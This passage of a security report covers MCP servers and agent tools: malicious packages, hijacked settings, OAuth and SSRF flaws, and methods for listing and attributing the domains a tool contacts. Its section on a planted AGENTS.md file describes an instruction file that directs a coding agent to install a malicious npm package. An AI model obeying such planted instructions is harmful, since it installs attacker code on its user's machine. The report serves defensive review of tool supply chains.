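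The damage figure is more reliable than the one for postmark-mcp because anyone can read payments on a public blockchain. The clipboard program replaces a copied crypto address with one of 23 that the attackers control. Those addresses had received about $49,900 at mid-November prices, not counting transfers between the attackers' own wallets. Victims' losses may differ from this amount, and Apiiro published no count of victims. The total also excludes the value of stolen passwords and files. Only two of the 36 repositories were MCP servers, so much of the money may have come from people who installed the trading bots and wallet tools in the others.

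Apiiro connected the operation to a wave of malicious repositories that Oliver Zehentleitner had documented in April, because both delivered the same stealer. Attackers have used MCP servers as bait in other campaigns. Straiker, an AI security company, described a cloned server for the Oura health-tracking ring that people could find through GitHub search or an MCP registry. The clone ultimately delivered a program that steals data.

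### A domain changes hands

A lapsed domain can pass to a stranger without any change to the tool's code. The new owner can obtain a valid encryption certificate for it and answer requests from every host application that still has the URL in its configuration. Those requests may include tool arguments and saved access tokens.

In 2026, OX Security, a security software vendor, looked for such domains by analysing 15,465 publicly listed MCP servers from five registries, which had 5,095 distinct hostnames between them. *Welcome to the Jungle* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports the results. An OX researcher wrote the article to promote the company's full report and a webinar.

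OX found that 2.3% of the hostnames, about 117, no longer led to an IP address. Six of these were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. A hostname can also stop working because the domain's owner deleted it, and nobody else can register that hostname while the owner keeps the domain. The 2.3% therefore mostly measures abandoned servers, and about one hostname in 850 is at immediate risk of takeover.

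OX's article describes no actual takeover and does not give the number of host applications that still called the six domains. Even one such application could be serious if a company's agents used it every day. Still, the survey measures exposure, so its figures don't belong in a count of incidents.

Another 0.45% of the hostnames, about 23, belonged to consumer tunnelling services, mainly ngrok. These services give a program on a personal computer a public web address, and OX infers that many of the machines were on home networks. The registrable domain in such an address identifies the tunnelling company, not the person running the server. A developer might use a tunnel for a short test and forget to remove the listing.

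OX also reports that 15.6% of the hostnames led to infrastructure outside the United States, including 19 in China and 18 in Russia. Whether this is a problem depends on the user. A French company may prefer a server in France, and a company with no sensitive data to send may not care. OX warns more generally that a server's location can change after a review, because an operator can start on an American address and later route traffic elsewhere. A remote server may also run different code from what is in its public repository.

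### Redirected settings and logins

Many programs read the address of an outside service from a settings file or from another server. Anyone who can change that address can divert traffic without changing the program's code.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a flaw of this kind until January 2026. The agent normally sends its requests to Anthropic, but a setting called `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` can change the destination. A company might use it to route requests through its own gateway. The setting can also be stored in a code repository, so a user who downloads someone else's project may also get a destination chosen by its author.

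Claude Code asks users whether they trust a project before working on it. The Hacker News (2026), citing Anthropic's advisory, reports that affected versions read the project's settings and sent requests before asking. The requests could include the user's API key, which would let an attacker use the account. Donenfeld and Vanunu of the security company Check Point reported the problem in *Caught in the Hook* (2026), and Anthropic fixed it in version 2.0.65.

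A user would be unlikely to notice the diversion. According to Backslash Security, another vendor, the attacker's server can reply just as the real API would, and Claude Code's output does not mention the address it contacted. A connection log would show an unfamiliar host instead of Anthropic's.

Researchers disagree with Anthropic about how far Claude Code should guard against later changes to its settings. The security company Mitiga reported in April 2026 that an attacker could rewrite the URLs of MCP servers in Claude Code's configuration. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied two days later that the finding was out of scope, essentially because the user had already consented. Belt's *MCP OAuth Metadata Bypass* lists a related finding. Claude Code stored a user's approval of an MCP server under the server's name alone, so someone who could edit the configuration could substitute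 another program under that name without triggering a new prompt. Anthropic also treated that report as outside its threat model. Whoever is responsible for preventing such changes, companies can detect a substituted address by monitoring server URLs, as Mitiga advises.

Criminals have diverted model traffic in at least one campaign by distributing an altered coding agent. A fake investment programme called Apex Accelerator offered crypto start-ups free AI credits and coding tools through npm packages. Elastic Security Labs found that the operation had repackaged a legitimate coding agent so that its requests to AI models passed through the attackers' services. The Hacker News' *Fake Web3 Accelerator Uses npm Packages to Spread Malware* (2026) reports that the packages also installed data-stealing programs and backdoors. The attackers presented one package as an MCP server with 18 security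 tools, but its audits produced invented findings. A coding agent's requests often contain source code, so whoever relays them can collect a company's work without searching its computers.

#### Instructions planted in a folder

Coding agents also read instruction files from the folder they start in. In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder of a customer's machine. It contained an instruction to install `function-color`, a known malicious npm package. This file directed the agent to new code, whereas the Claude Code setting changed where the agent sent its ordinary requests.

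Forever says it stopped the agent before any of the package's code ran. Its executive summary warns that a website can place an AGENTS.md file on a visitor's computer, but David (2026) notes in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that Forever could not determine how the file in this incident had arrived. In Forever's tests, similar files took control of both OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code. The evidence therefore consists of one blocked attempt and a set of demonstrations. David advises against starting an agent in Downloads or any other folder whose contents the user does not control.

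#### Login details sent to the wrong server

A flaw in the official MCP Python SDK, the toolkit that many developers use to build MCP software, put login credentials at risk. The flaw involved OAuth, a standard that lets an application use someone's account without learning the password. The user signs in with a login service, which gives the application a one-time code. The application sends this code, a secret that identifies the application, and a proof key to an address called the token endpoint, which returns an access token. The proof key, part of a scheme called PKCE, prevents a thief who has only the code from using it.

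An application may not know which login service an MCP server uses, so it asks the server. Affected versions of the SDK did not always check the response. A malicious server could respond with a genuine sign-in page and a token endpoint belonging to the attacker. After the user signed in on the real page, the application would send the authorization code, client secret and proof key to the attacker. The Model Context Protocol draft specification explains that PKCE does not prevent this because the application itself sends the proof key.

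Cycode, the security company that reported the flaw, completed the exchange in a test and obtained a working access token with whatever permissions the user had granted to the application. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) lists the flaw's severity as 7.5 out of 10 for applications that log in without a person present and 6.5 for those that need someone to sign in. The loss of the client secret is more lasting because the secret works until someone changes it.

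The flaw affected versions 1.9.1 to 1.29.1 and 2.0.0 to 2.1.1 when an application connected over the web to a server it didn't control. Versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0 work out which login service to expect and reject details that name a different one. However, applications that log in without a person remain exposed after the upgrade unless their developers also fill in a new `issuer` setting. Python hides the warning that version 1.30.0 gives about this by default, so some developers have probably upgraded without filling it in.

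Belt had publicly described the same kind of attack earlier in 2026, well before the fix, after Anthropic closed his report as a duplicate of a known issue. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp package* lists a related flaw in the same SDK. If the correct MCP server answered with a redirect to another host, the client followed it and sent along custom headers, which could contain an API key. For some types of redirect, it also sent the request body.

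Reading the SDK's code would not reveal these destinations, because another server supplies them while the program runs. A connection log would include them, but logins often involve a separate company such as Google or Okta, so an extra host during sign-in looks normal. It is more useful to check whether the token endpoint belongs to the login service the user has an account with.

### Requests to internal addresses

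In server-side request forgery, an outsider makes a server contact an address that the outsider could not reach directly, such as the cloud credential address in Syed's example. A server inside a company's network may also be able to reach databases and administration pages.

Independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin reported this flaw in MCP servers from Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate (DINUM) and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. All five have fixed it. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) distinguishes the details in Google's public advisory from those in Mohiuddin's own account.

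The best-documented case is Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, which did not check the IP address it was about to contact or adequately limit redirects. A crafted value in one field could therefore send the toolbox's requests to internal or external hosts. The flaw affected versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 and has a severity score of 8.0 out of 10.

Google's fix adds lists of allowed and blocked IP ranges and a guard against DNS rebinding, in which an attacker's domain resolves to a harmless address when the server checks it and to an internal one when the server connects. Detection methods that look only at hostnames can miss this, because an ordinary public domain can resolve to a machine inside the network. Logs therefore also need to record the IP address of each connection.

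The JPMorgan case shows how unevenly developers apply such checks. According to Mohiuddin, one of the two content-fetching tools in JPMorgan's documentation-search server compared the domain with an allowlist, while the other fetched any URL it received. JPMorgan had adapted the server from an AWS project that never fetched URLs supplied by the caller, so JPMorgan's developers seem to have introduced the flaw.

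Mohiuddin argued in May 2026 that the problem is structural, and predicted that teams that share no code or owner would all produce it. The five reports fit that prediction. They don't establish how common the flaw is, because he was looking for it. Hou and colleagues confirmed only two cases in their much larger search. Mohiuddin says five US federal MCP servers still have open findings, including one for veterans' benefit claims.

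A malicious server can also use this technique against its users. GitLab lists another advisory about how the Python SDK handled output schemas, which describe the form of a tool's results. A schema can refer to definitions at another address, and the SDK fetched them automatically, so a server could make the client request a page from the user's own network or read a local file.

### Harmless causes

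Most software contacts hosts that its users have never heard of. A common reason is telemetry, the usage statistics and crash reports that programs send to their developers, often through a specialist company. An MCP server may include a library that sends its own telemetry, so even the server's publisher may not know about the connection.

Updates also cause connections to unfamiliar hosts. A server that installs its dependencies at launch contacts a package registry and perhaps a separate host for the package files. These connections tend to come in a burst and then stop, and their number can change when a dependency changes. The fake crypto-exchange servers also installed ordinary dependencies in the seconds before they fetched their payload, so a reviewer who dismissed all launch traffic as installation would have missed the attack.

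Content delivery networks make it harder to tell who owns an endpoint. They keep copies of a website's files on servers around the world and answer requests on its behalf, so the IP address, and sometimes the hostname, belongs to the delivery company. Cloudflare's presence in the MIOU traffic was not suspicious in itself, because many legitimate tools use it.

Some tools contact new hosts because the user asked them to. Apart from its blind copies, postmark-mcp could do this through its `sendEmail` tool, which accepted a list of web addresses for attachments and downloaded each file. A user who attached a brochure from a supplier's website would have caused a connection to a host that appears nowhere in the code. Other unfamiliar hosts appear for commercial reasons, as with the advertising links that Pouryousef and colleagues found in tool results.

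Malicious traffic can look much like telemetry. OSV's *Malicious code in mcp-server-pg (npm)* (2026) describes a package that sent data to a fixed address during installation in July 2026. The hostname began with `npm-package-logger` and ended in `run.app`, a domain Google provides for its cloud customers' programs. A connection log would have shown one short message to a cloud host, much as it would for a harmless installation counter. The message contained the user's name, the computer's name, project details and contributors' email addresses.

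## Extracting the domains a tool references

To judge whether a tool's endpoints are expected, a reviewer first needs a list of them. Searching the source code for web addresses is a start, but it will pick up links from comments and tests and miss hosts that appear only in the tool's settings or in a library it uses.

### The extraction procedure

The reviewer works from the tool's published files and from the entries that host applications use to find and start it.

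1. Download the exact release that users install, check its hash against the registry's, and unpack it without running anything.
2. Read the structured fields that hold addresses: the `servers` field of an OpenAPI file, the registry entry, and the launch command and other settings in the host application's configuration.
3. Read each tool's description and schemas, including any default and example values.
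4. Parse the source code, find the function behind each tool, and find the calls that open network connections. Trace each address back to the places where its parts are set.
5. Search all the files, including documentation, tests and data, for URLs, bare hostnames, IP addresses, email addresses and webhook identifiers. Decode any text in percent-encoding or base64, two common ways of rewriting text in a restricted set of characters, and search the result.
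6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for the packages that the tool depends on, at the versions it would install.
7. Normalise each host, assign it a role and write one record per reference. Also write a record for every network call whose host is still unknown.

The first step uses the released package rather than the public repository, which may not match what users receive. Pouryousef and colleagues did this for 122,656 packages.

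In an OpenAPI file, `servers` is a list of base addresses. An address can contain a variable, as in `https://{region}.example.com`, so one entry may stand for several hosts. A single operation can also override the main list with its own address. *Statically Checking Web API Requests in JavaScript* (Wittern, Ying et al., 2017) describes the older Swagger 2.0 format, which splits the base address into `schemes`, `host` and `basePath`. A program that looks only for complete URLs would miss the host there. Either format may also name a token endpoint for logins, which needs a separate record because it receives credentials.

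*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) explains how host applications store an MCP server's settings. A remote server's settings contain a `url`, while a local server's contain a `command`, its arguments and sometimes environment variables. The arguments can include a remote destination. For example, mcp-remote runs on the user's machine but relays messages to the server whose URL follows it in the launch command. Registry entries are less uniform. The catalogue mcp.so can display an example configuration, while the other catalogues of this kind that Li and Gao studied usually link to an outside page for it.

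A single agent skill can declare dependencies from npm, pip, cargo, brew and other package managers (*skills registry threat models*, 2026). npm also lets a package specify a dependency by URL instead of by registry name. The URL's domain belongs in the list too, because the installation contacts it.

### Three ways to read the same code

This invented weather tool contacts four hosts in ten lines of Python:

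```python
import os, requests
from crashlog import Client
PREFIX = "https://maps."
DOMAIN = "example.org"
STATS = os.getenv("STATS_URL", "https://stats.example.net")
def forecast(city):
    requests.get(PREFIX + DOMAIN, params={"q": city})
    requests.post(STATS, json={"city": city})
    Client().send("lookup", city)
    return requests.get("https://api.example.co.uk/forecast", params={"q": city}).text
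```

Line 10 contains a complete URL, and line 7 builds one by joining two constants. Line 8 uses the address in the environment variable `STATS_URL`, or the default from line 5 if that variable is unset. Line 9 uses an SDK (a library for working with a particular service), in this case an imaginary crash-reporting client whose host, `in.crashlog.example`, appears only in the client's own package.

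| Reference | Text search | Syntax tree | Data-flow analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal URL (line 10) | `api.example.co.uk` | The host, and the call that uses it | The host, and the fact that it receives `city` |
| Two constants (lines 3, 4 and 7) | The fragments `https://maps.` and `example.org` | A request to `PREFIX + DOMAIN` | `maps.example.org` |
| Environment default (lines 5 and 8) | `stats.example.net` | The host, as the default for `STATS_URL` | A request to that host or to the value of `STATS_URL` |
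| SDK client (lines 2 and 9) | No host | The package name, `crashlog` | `in.crashlog.example`, if the analysis covers the package |

#### Text search

Text search looks for strings shaped like addresses. It is fast, works on code in any programming language and covers files that a parser cannot read. A strict pattern that requires `https://` finds two of the four hosts in full. A looser pattern that accepts any words joined by dots also finds `example.org`, but it wrongly reports `requests.post` from line 8 as a host. Checking the ending against the list of top-level domains does not remove this false match, because `.post` is a top-level domain.

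Large packages produce many such errors. RiskyPlugins' *Is "@digipair/skill-mcp" on MCP Registry Safe to Install?* lists 456 supposed domains that a scanner found in one MCP package. They include the JavaScript expressions `date.now` and `tool.inputschema.properties`, as well as links to Stack Overflow and technical documentation. The scanner rated the package "critical", and 598 of its 642 findings were similar extracted strings.

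#### Syntax-tree parsing

A parser converts code into a syntax tree, which shows each function call and its arguments. In the tree, `requests.post` is clearly a function, and comments are separate from code. But for line 7, the tree gives only the names `PREFIX` and `DOMAIN`, so a further step has to look up their values.

The tree also helps match a reference to a tool, since one server may offer dozens of tools. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) describes a program that finds MCP tools by comparing the tree with the patterns developers use to register them. Zha and colleagues then separate the code for each tool, so that a host found in one function is not attributed to every tool on the server. According to Hou and colleagues, the general-purpose analyser Snyk Code mainly recognises simple tool declarations, such as those of the FastMCP library.

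#### Data-flow analysis

Data-flow analysis follows values through a program. Wittern and colleagues used it to recover web addresses from JavaScript. Their analyser works out which functions call which, finds the calls that send web requests, and traces each address back through the statements that affect it. In one of their examples, one function assembles a Google Maps address and another sends the request, so no single line contains both the full address and the request. The analyser leaves a named gap, such as `{aid}`, for any part that is unknown until the program runs. If a request could go to several addresses, it keeps all of them.

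Wittern and colleagues compared 6,575 requests with published API specifications. Their analyser had 96.0% precision in deciding whether a request's URL and method matched a specification. That figure covers only requests for which a specification was available, so it does not measure how many requests the analyser missed. The analyser read one file at a time and recognised only calls made with jQuery, a popular library for web pages.

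Tracing addresses through whole applications can take much longer. *Security Header Fields in HTTP Clients* (2021) reconstructed URLs from Android apps on a 32-core machine with a limit of 30 minutes per app, and some analyses still did not finish.

A partly recovered URL may be enough to identify the domain. Stringoid, an Android analyser described in *Who you gonna call?* (2017), produces URL patterns from code that joins or formats strings. A gap in the path, as in `api.example.com/users/{id}`, does not affect the domain. With a gap in the subdomain, as in `{region}.example.com`, the registrable domain is known but the exact host is not. If the gap covers the whole host, neither is known.

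For the crash-reporting client, the analyser has to continue into the SDK's code or consult a table of known SDKs and their default hosts. Analysers that skip this step miss real connections. *Do Skill Descriptions Tell the Truth?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes 14 of its analyser's 15 misses to keyword rules that overlook SDK clients and similar indirect calls.

Methods that take more work do not always find more. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) tested a scanner on 540 skills, half of them malicious. The scanner's information-flow analysis caught nothing that pattern matching had missed, but it looked only for base64 encoding combined with external network access, so the result is weak evidence about tracing addresses. A reviewer can save effort by searching all the text first, then parsing the code to separate calls from comments,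 and using data-flow analysis only for calls whose host is still unknown.

### Recording each reference

Two of the records for the weather tool might look like this:

| Field | Two constants | SDK client |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | `forecast` | `forecast` |
| Version | 1.4.0 | 1.4.0, with `crashlog` 2.1.0 |
| File and line | `server.py`, line 7 | `crashlog/client.py`, line 12 |
| Raw string | `"https://maps." + "example.org"` | `"https://in.crashlog.example"` |
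| Normalised host | `maps.example.org` | `in.crashlog.example` |
| Role | Called by code | Called by code |

A URL that appears in both a comment and a request gets two records, because only the request sends anything. Keeping the raw string lets another reviewer check the normalised host. Public vulnerability databases hold some of the same information. For example, OSV's *MAL-2026-5476*, an entry for a malicious npm package named mcp-server-fetch, lists two affected versions, a domain, and the path and hash of an evidence file. The hash identifies the exact copy of the file.

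A domain that a tool references may be called by its code, shown in its documentation, used in a test or returned in a result. Advertising links, for example, are returned in results, and the tool gives them to the model without necessarily contacting the advertiser.

A count of domains can mislead if it ignores these roles. *50% of AI Skills Include External Packages or URLs* reports that 522,456 of 1,046,413 distinct skills reference an external URL. PromptArmor, the security company that published it, says these references lead agents to exchange data with untrusted third parties. But 82,084 skills link to documentation or reference pages, and 65,269 contain placeholder or example addresses. These groups overlap with others, so they can't simply be subtracted from the total. Pouryousef and colleagues had a similar problem when they searched packages for advertising. About two-thirds of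 the packages they flagged either mentioned advertising without serving any or matched by accident, as when "AD" stood for Microsoft's Active Directory.

Documentation needs more care in agent skills because the agent may follow it. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) identifies 152 skills with instructions to download and run remote code, although every scanner in the study had rated them clean. The commands fetched from 48 domains. Such commands are common in installation guides and are not necessarily attacks, but a reviewer who treated SKILL.md as harmless documentation would leave all 48 domains off the list of likely connections. It makes sense to record instructions to contact a host separately from links for further reading.

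These instructions don't always contain a complete URL. PromptArmor reproduces part of a malicious skill that directs Windows users to a file on GitHub and Mac users to a page on rentry.co, a site where anyone can post text. Both addresses appear there without `https://`, so a text search that requires that prefix would miss them.

### Normalising hosts

One host can be written in several ways. Normalisation converts these to a single form, so a reviewer doesn't count the same host twice or overlook a match with a known domain.

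A standard URL parser should first separate the host from the rest of the address. In `https://api.example.co.uk@files.example.net/`, the host is `files.example.net`, but a simple text search could report `api.example.co.uk`, which is a username.

Hostnames are case-insensitive, so `API.Example.co.uk` becomes `api.example.co.uk`. A trailing dot can also be removed. The port, which follows a colon, is not part of the hostname. Port 443 is the default for `https` and adds no information, but an unusual port is worth keeping in the raw string because another program may be listening there.

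The domain name system handles internationalised names, which contain characters outside the basic Latin alphabet, in an ASCII form that begins with `xn--`. For example, `bücher.example` becomes `xn--bcher-kva.example`. Converting every name to this form exposes lookalikes. A Cyrillic "а" looks almost identical to a Latin "a" on screen, but a name containing it gets an `xn--` form while the genuine name does not.

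A URL may also contain an IP address instead of a hostname. IP addresses have no registrable domain, so they need a category such as public, private or local to the machine. They can also be written in unfamiliar forms. For example, many programs read `http://2852039166/` as 169.254.169.254, the cloud credential address. PromptArmor found 1,127 skills that referred to a cloud credential address. A scanner that kept only domain names would have missed the numeric ones.

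#### Shared suffixes

The last step is to find the registrable domain with the Public Suffix List. The list has one division for suffixes run by domain registries, such as `co.uk`, and another for suffixes that private companies share among their customers, such as `github.io`. Some software reads only the registry division by default, which gives the wrong result for many tools.

The domain in OSV's entry for mcp-server-fetch is `npx-canary-log.vulnerable-live.workers.dev`. Cloudflare gives its customers names under `workers.dev`, so software that used only the registry division would treat `workers.dev` as the registrable domain and group the malicious package with every other customer's programs. Using both divisions gives `vulnerable-live.workers.dev`, which identifies one customer.

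Shared suffixes are common among remote MCP servers. *Exposed by Design* names Vercel, Railway and Hugging Face Spaces among the services that developers use to host them, with hostnames under `vercel.app`, `railway.app` and `hf.space`. Companies have to request entries in the private division of the Public Suffix List, so subdomains of an unlisted suffix may still have different owners. A reviewer may need to add missing suffixes by hand.

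Some services separate their customers by path, which no list of suffixes can capture. GitHub, for example, puts the account name after `github.com/`. PromptArmor found skills that fetched malicious files from public GitHub repositories. A record containing only `github.com` would not distinguish these skills from the many that link to ordinary projects, so the raw string has to keep the path.

### Email addresses and webhooks

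The recipient of data may be an email address that does not appear in any URL, as with the blind-copy address in postmark-mcp. A reviewer should extract the whole address as well as its domain, because the domain identifies the recipient's organisation only if the organisation has its own, and many people share a domain such as `gmail.com`.

Webhooks cause the same difficulty. A webhook is an address at which one service accepts messages from another. Anyone with a Discord account can create one that posts messages to a channel they control. Its address starts with `discord.com/api/webhooks/`, followed by an identifier and a secret token. A list of domains would show `discord.com` whether a developer used the webhook to receive crash reports or an attacker used it to collect passwords.

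Telegram bots use a shared host too, with the bot's token in the path and the receiving chat's identifier in the request. Glama, a directory of MCP servers, lists a tool that checks the installation scripts of npm packages for endpoints at Discord, Telegram and Pastebin, among other warning signs. The service's name alone is weak evidence because many tools legitimately send chat messages. Recording the identifier lets a reviewer see whether a new version has changed the recipient or whether two unrelated packages send data to the same channel. The record should mask the secret token, because anyone who has it can use the webhook or bot.

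### The domains ChatGPT displays

In ChatGPT, a custom GPT that uses Actions has a "Privacy settings" button, which opens a list of the domains the GPT uses, with links to their privacy policies. *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents GPTs-ThirdSpy, a program that collects these lists. Because ChatGPT's website blocks common browser-automation tools, the program simulates mouse clicks at fixed positions on a Mac's screen.

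The researchers ran it on the 500 most popular GPTs, ranked by number of conversations:

| Domains displayed | GPTs |
|---|---|
| None | 409 |
| One | 79 |
| Two or more | 12 |

These counts imply that 91 GPTs, or 18.2%, used outside services. The paper also gives this number as 109, but elsewhere it gives 109 as the number of domains, which makes more sense. If 79 GPTs had one domain each, the other 12 would have had 30 between them.

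Wu and colleagues had found Actions in only 4.6% of their much larger collection. Popular GPTs may have been more likely to use Actions, although the two studies collected their data at different times.

The lists need normalising because one organisation can appear under several hostnames. One GPT in the study, AI PDF Drive, displayed `account.myaidrive.com`, `aipdf.myaidrive.com` and `pdf-creator.myaidrive.com`, which all share the registrable domain `myaidrive.com`. Yan and colleagues call all the displayed services third-party, but this domain appears to belong to the GPT's own publisher. An outside catalogue recorded only two of the three hostnames, so reading ChatGPT's own list gave a more complete result.

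### What extraction misses

Sometimes a tool gets a destination only after it starts. It may download a settings file that contains the address, follow a redirect, or accept a URL from the model. In each case, data-flow analysis can find the network call but not its final host. A record with an unknown host is still useful. For a web-page reader that accepts any URL, the record shows the reviewer that no fixed list can describe the tool's destinations.

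Some tools also download part of their own code. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes a server that loads its core functions from an outside content delivery network. Extraction would find the network's host, but the downloaded code could contact other hosts and could change without a new release of the package. GPT Actions that load further Actions have the same problem.

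Generated code causes a similar gap. An agent skill may ask the model to write a script, so the script doesn't exist when the reviewer examines the skill. The model might choose a different library or web service each time. Malicious authors can also encrypt code or assemble it from fragments, leaving no readable address in the published files. Bhardwaj acknowledges that skills that construct URLs as they run may need to be tested while running.

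If a remote server's operator keeps the code private, the reviewer can extract only the server's address from the configuration and any hosts named in the server's tool list. Even published code may not show every domain the deployed server references. *Exposed by Design* warns that a deployed server can differ from its public version because the operator has added settings, wrapped it in other software or installed a different release.

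## Establishing who controls a domain

A reviewer who has extracted a tool's hosts still has to find out which organisations run them. The usual first step is to apply a rule from web measurement, which treats an endpoint as third-party if its registrable domain differs from the publisher's. *Review of Cookie Synchronization Detection Methods* (2023) describes how Englehardt and colleagues applied this rule to websites. They compared the registrable domain of the page a visitor had opened with that of each request the page made, using the Public Suffix List to find both. Wu and colleagues used the same comparison for GPT Actions.

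Suppose the publisher of the invented weather tool owns `example.co.uk`. The rule labels `api.example.co.uk` first-party and the tool's other three hosts third-party. A program can apply this rule to thousands of tools in seconds, but the rule compares names, which are only indirect evidence of who controls a host.

### Two errors of the domain rule

The rule treats one company as several when it uses more than one domain. *Third-party Service Dependencies and Centralization Around the World* (2021) gives the example of `youtube.com`, whose name servers (the machines that answer requests for its addresses) are under `google.com`. Under the rule, these name servers count as third-party, although Google runs both domains.

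Comparing the spelling of domain names doesn't reliably show whether the same organization controls them. *A First Look at Related Website Sets* (McQuistin, Snyder and colleagues, 2024) examines a list in which site owners declare their related sites to Google's Chrome browser. The list connects `autobild.de` with `bild.de`, but also `nourishingpursuits.com` with `cafemedia.com`, whose names look unrelated. Visiting the sites may not be much more reliable than comparing their names. In a test with 30 participants who visited them, 42 of 114 answers about related pairs wrongly called the sites unrelated. Even a declared relationship doesn't prove common ownership, because Chrome's list also accepts sites that are only affiliated.

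A program that uses both divisions of the Public Suffix List can mistake one company's domains for those of separate companies. The August 2025 copy of the list contains `googleapis.com`, so the program treats `maps.googleapis.com` and `storage.googleapis.com` as separate registrable domains, although Google runs both.

The opposite error occurs when many owners share one domain. *WhoTracks.Me* (2018) describes several trackers that used addresses on the Cloudfront delivery network instead of their own domains, so grouping by domain merged them into one. MCP servers often share domains too. In *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, Sohail (2026) reached 76 remote servers, 56 of them under `run.tools`, which belongs to the hosting company Smithery. Most of the sample came from Smithery's registry, so the proportion doesn't describe MCP servers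 in general. But grouping by domain would still assign all 56 to one owner unless the suffix list included `run.tools`.

The August 2025 copy has no entry under the name of Smithery or Railway, another common host for MCP servers. Such gaps are understandable, because only one or two volunteers maintained the whole list, which had 9,087 entries at the time, according to *Present and Future of the Public Suffix List* (2023), a report by M3AAWG, an industry group that fights online abuse.

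IP addresses are even less specific evidence of who controls a domain. *Empirically Measuring Data Localization in the EU* (2025) treats two domains as one company if their addresses belong to the same network. This rule suited the study's aim of counting third-party trackers cautiously. In Sohail's sample, it would assign 65 of the 76 servers to a single owner, because those 65 were all in Cloudflare's network.

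### Evidence about the publisher

Applying the rule also requires knowing which domain belongs to the publisher. The official Model Context Protocol registry supplies some evidence, because publishers must log in to list a server, and how they log in determines which names they can use. Someone who logs in with the GitHub account `alice` can publish only under `io.github.alice/`. To publish under `com.example/`, a developer must put a public key in the DNS records of `example.com`, or in a file on its website, and sign the login with the matching private key.

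This check shows that the publisher controlled the domain or account at login. It does not identify the company behind the name or cover the endpoints that the server contacts. A stranger who bought the domain after it expired would also pass. The registry tries every valid key it finds in the domain's records, so a retired key that the owner forgot to remove still works for anyone who has a copy. A name such as `io.github.alice` gives the reviewer no company domain to compare.

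Anthropic's directory policy requires developers to verify that they own or control every API endpoint and domain their software connects to, except in plugins that use approved connectors. The company's submission checklist also permits APIs that a server "legitimately" proxies. Anthropic scans each submission automatically and by default lists it as a "Community" connector. Reviewers test each tool only for listings that the company selects for its "Verified" label. A listing is therefore weak evidence that every endpoint is first-party.

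### Evidence about the other domains

#### Ownership lists

An ownership list maps domains to organisations. DuckDuckGo's Tracker Radar, one of the larger lists, covers more than 38,000 domains and 19,000 organisations, according to *Exposed* (2025). A good list can correct both errors of the domain rule. The database behind *WhoTracks.Me* can assign several domains to one company, and different subdomains of one domain to different companies. To find a host's owner, a program looks for the longest entry that matches the host.

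*Measuring third party tracker power across web and mobile* (2018) searched the code of mobile apps for URLs and matched the hosts against a list that also recorded parent companies and subsidiaries. A reviewer of MCP servers would do much the same.

These lists mainly cover companies that track people on websites and in apps. A small weather API is unlikely to be on one, so a missing entry gives no information about the host. Entries can also become outdated when one company buys another.

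#### Registration records

WHOIS is a public lookup system for domain registrations. A record gives the registrar (the company that sold the domain), the creation date and sometimes the organisation that registered it.

Mashood and Nabeel (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason About Brand Ownership?*, measured how much these records help. They chose 36 brands that criminals often impersonate, and collected up to 50 domains that each brand owned and 50 that it didn't. Four language models then judged whether each domain belonged to the brand. This is difficult because companies register names that look like an attacker's, such as Google's `google2.com`.

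Without outside tools, no model scored above 0.37 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. With WHOIS records, the four models scored between 0.77 and 0.86. The best result, 0.87, came from a model that could also search the web. It wrongly assigned only one domain to a brand but missed 295 of the 1,498 domains that the brands owned.

These scores probably overstate how well WHOIS works, because Mashood and Nabeel had used the same records to decide who owned many of the domains. The brands are also large companies, so results may be worse for individuals who publish MCP servers. Privacy services hide the registrant's name in many records, including those of Cloudflare and Discord.

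When a domain's owner is hidden, a reviewer should record the owner as unknown. *Anatomy of the Third-Party Web Tracking Ecosystem* (2014) instead assumed that a domain without usable records had no parent company, which can make a subsidiary look independent.

#### Certificates and DNS records

A website proves its identity with a certificate when it opens an encrypted connection, and one certificate can cover several hostnames. *Third-party Service Dependencies and Centralization Around the World* uses the hostnames on a certificate to correct the classification of YouTube's name servers. YouTube's certificate also covers `google.com`, so the method classes the name servers as the company's own. For domains that remain unclassified, it compares SOA records, which identify the party that administers a domain's DNS.

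Neither a shared certificate nor a matching SOA record proves that the same party controls two domains. A content delivery network can put unrelated customers on one certificate, and two businesses that use the same DNS provider may have matching SOA records.

Public certificate logs let a reviewer search for domains that contain a company's name. Mashood and Nabeel treated the results only as leads and checked each new domain in WHOIS. The WHOIS check matters because the owner of `example.net` can get a valid certificate for `google.example.net`.

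#### DNS aliases

A hostname under the publisher's domain can lead to another company's machines, because a DNS CNAME record can make one hostname an alias of another. In an example from *A machine learning approach for detecting CNAME cloaking-based tracking on the Web* (2020), `a.example.com` is an alias of `metric.tracker.com`. A program that contacts `a.example.com` connects to the tracking company, but the connection counts as first-party under the domain rule. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on web tracking, reports that roughly one in ten of the 10,000 most popular websites use aliases in this way.

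To find who receives the data, a reviewer looks up each host, follows any DNS aliases to the final hostname, and investigates who owns it. *Towards Understanding First-Party Cookie Tracking in the Field* (2022) did this for websites by recording Firefox's DNS lookups. Aliases are not suspicious in themselves, since content delivery networks depend on them. An alias can also change after the review.

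A publisher can also avoid aliases by pointing a subdomain directly at another company's IP address, which leaves no second name to follow, or by receiving the data on its own machine and forwarding it from there. *SoK* explains that defences on the user's side cannot stop this forwarding, because it happens between two servers. Remote MCP servers pose the same problem.

#### Blocklists

Blocklists such as EasyList record hosts and URL patterns connected with advertising or tracking. A reviewer can learn from a match what a host is known for, which may help explain why a tool contacts it, but the list may not name the host's owner. Blocklist maintainers mostly work from what people's browsers load, and agent tools use many hosts that browsers rarely contact.

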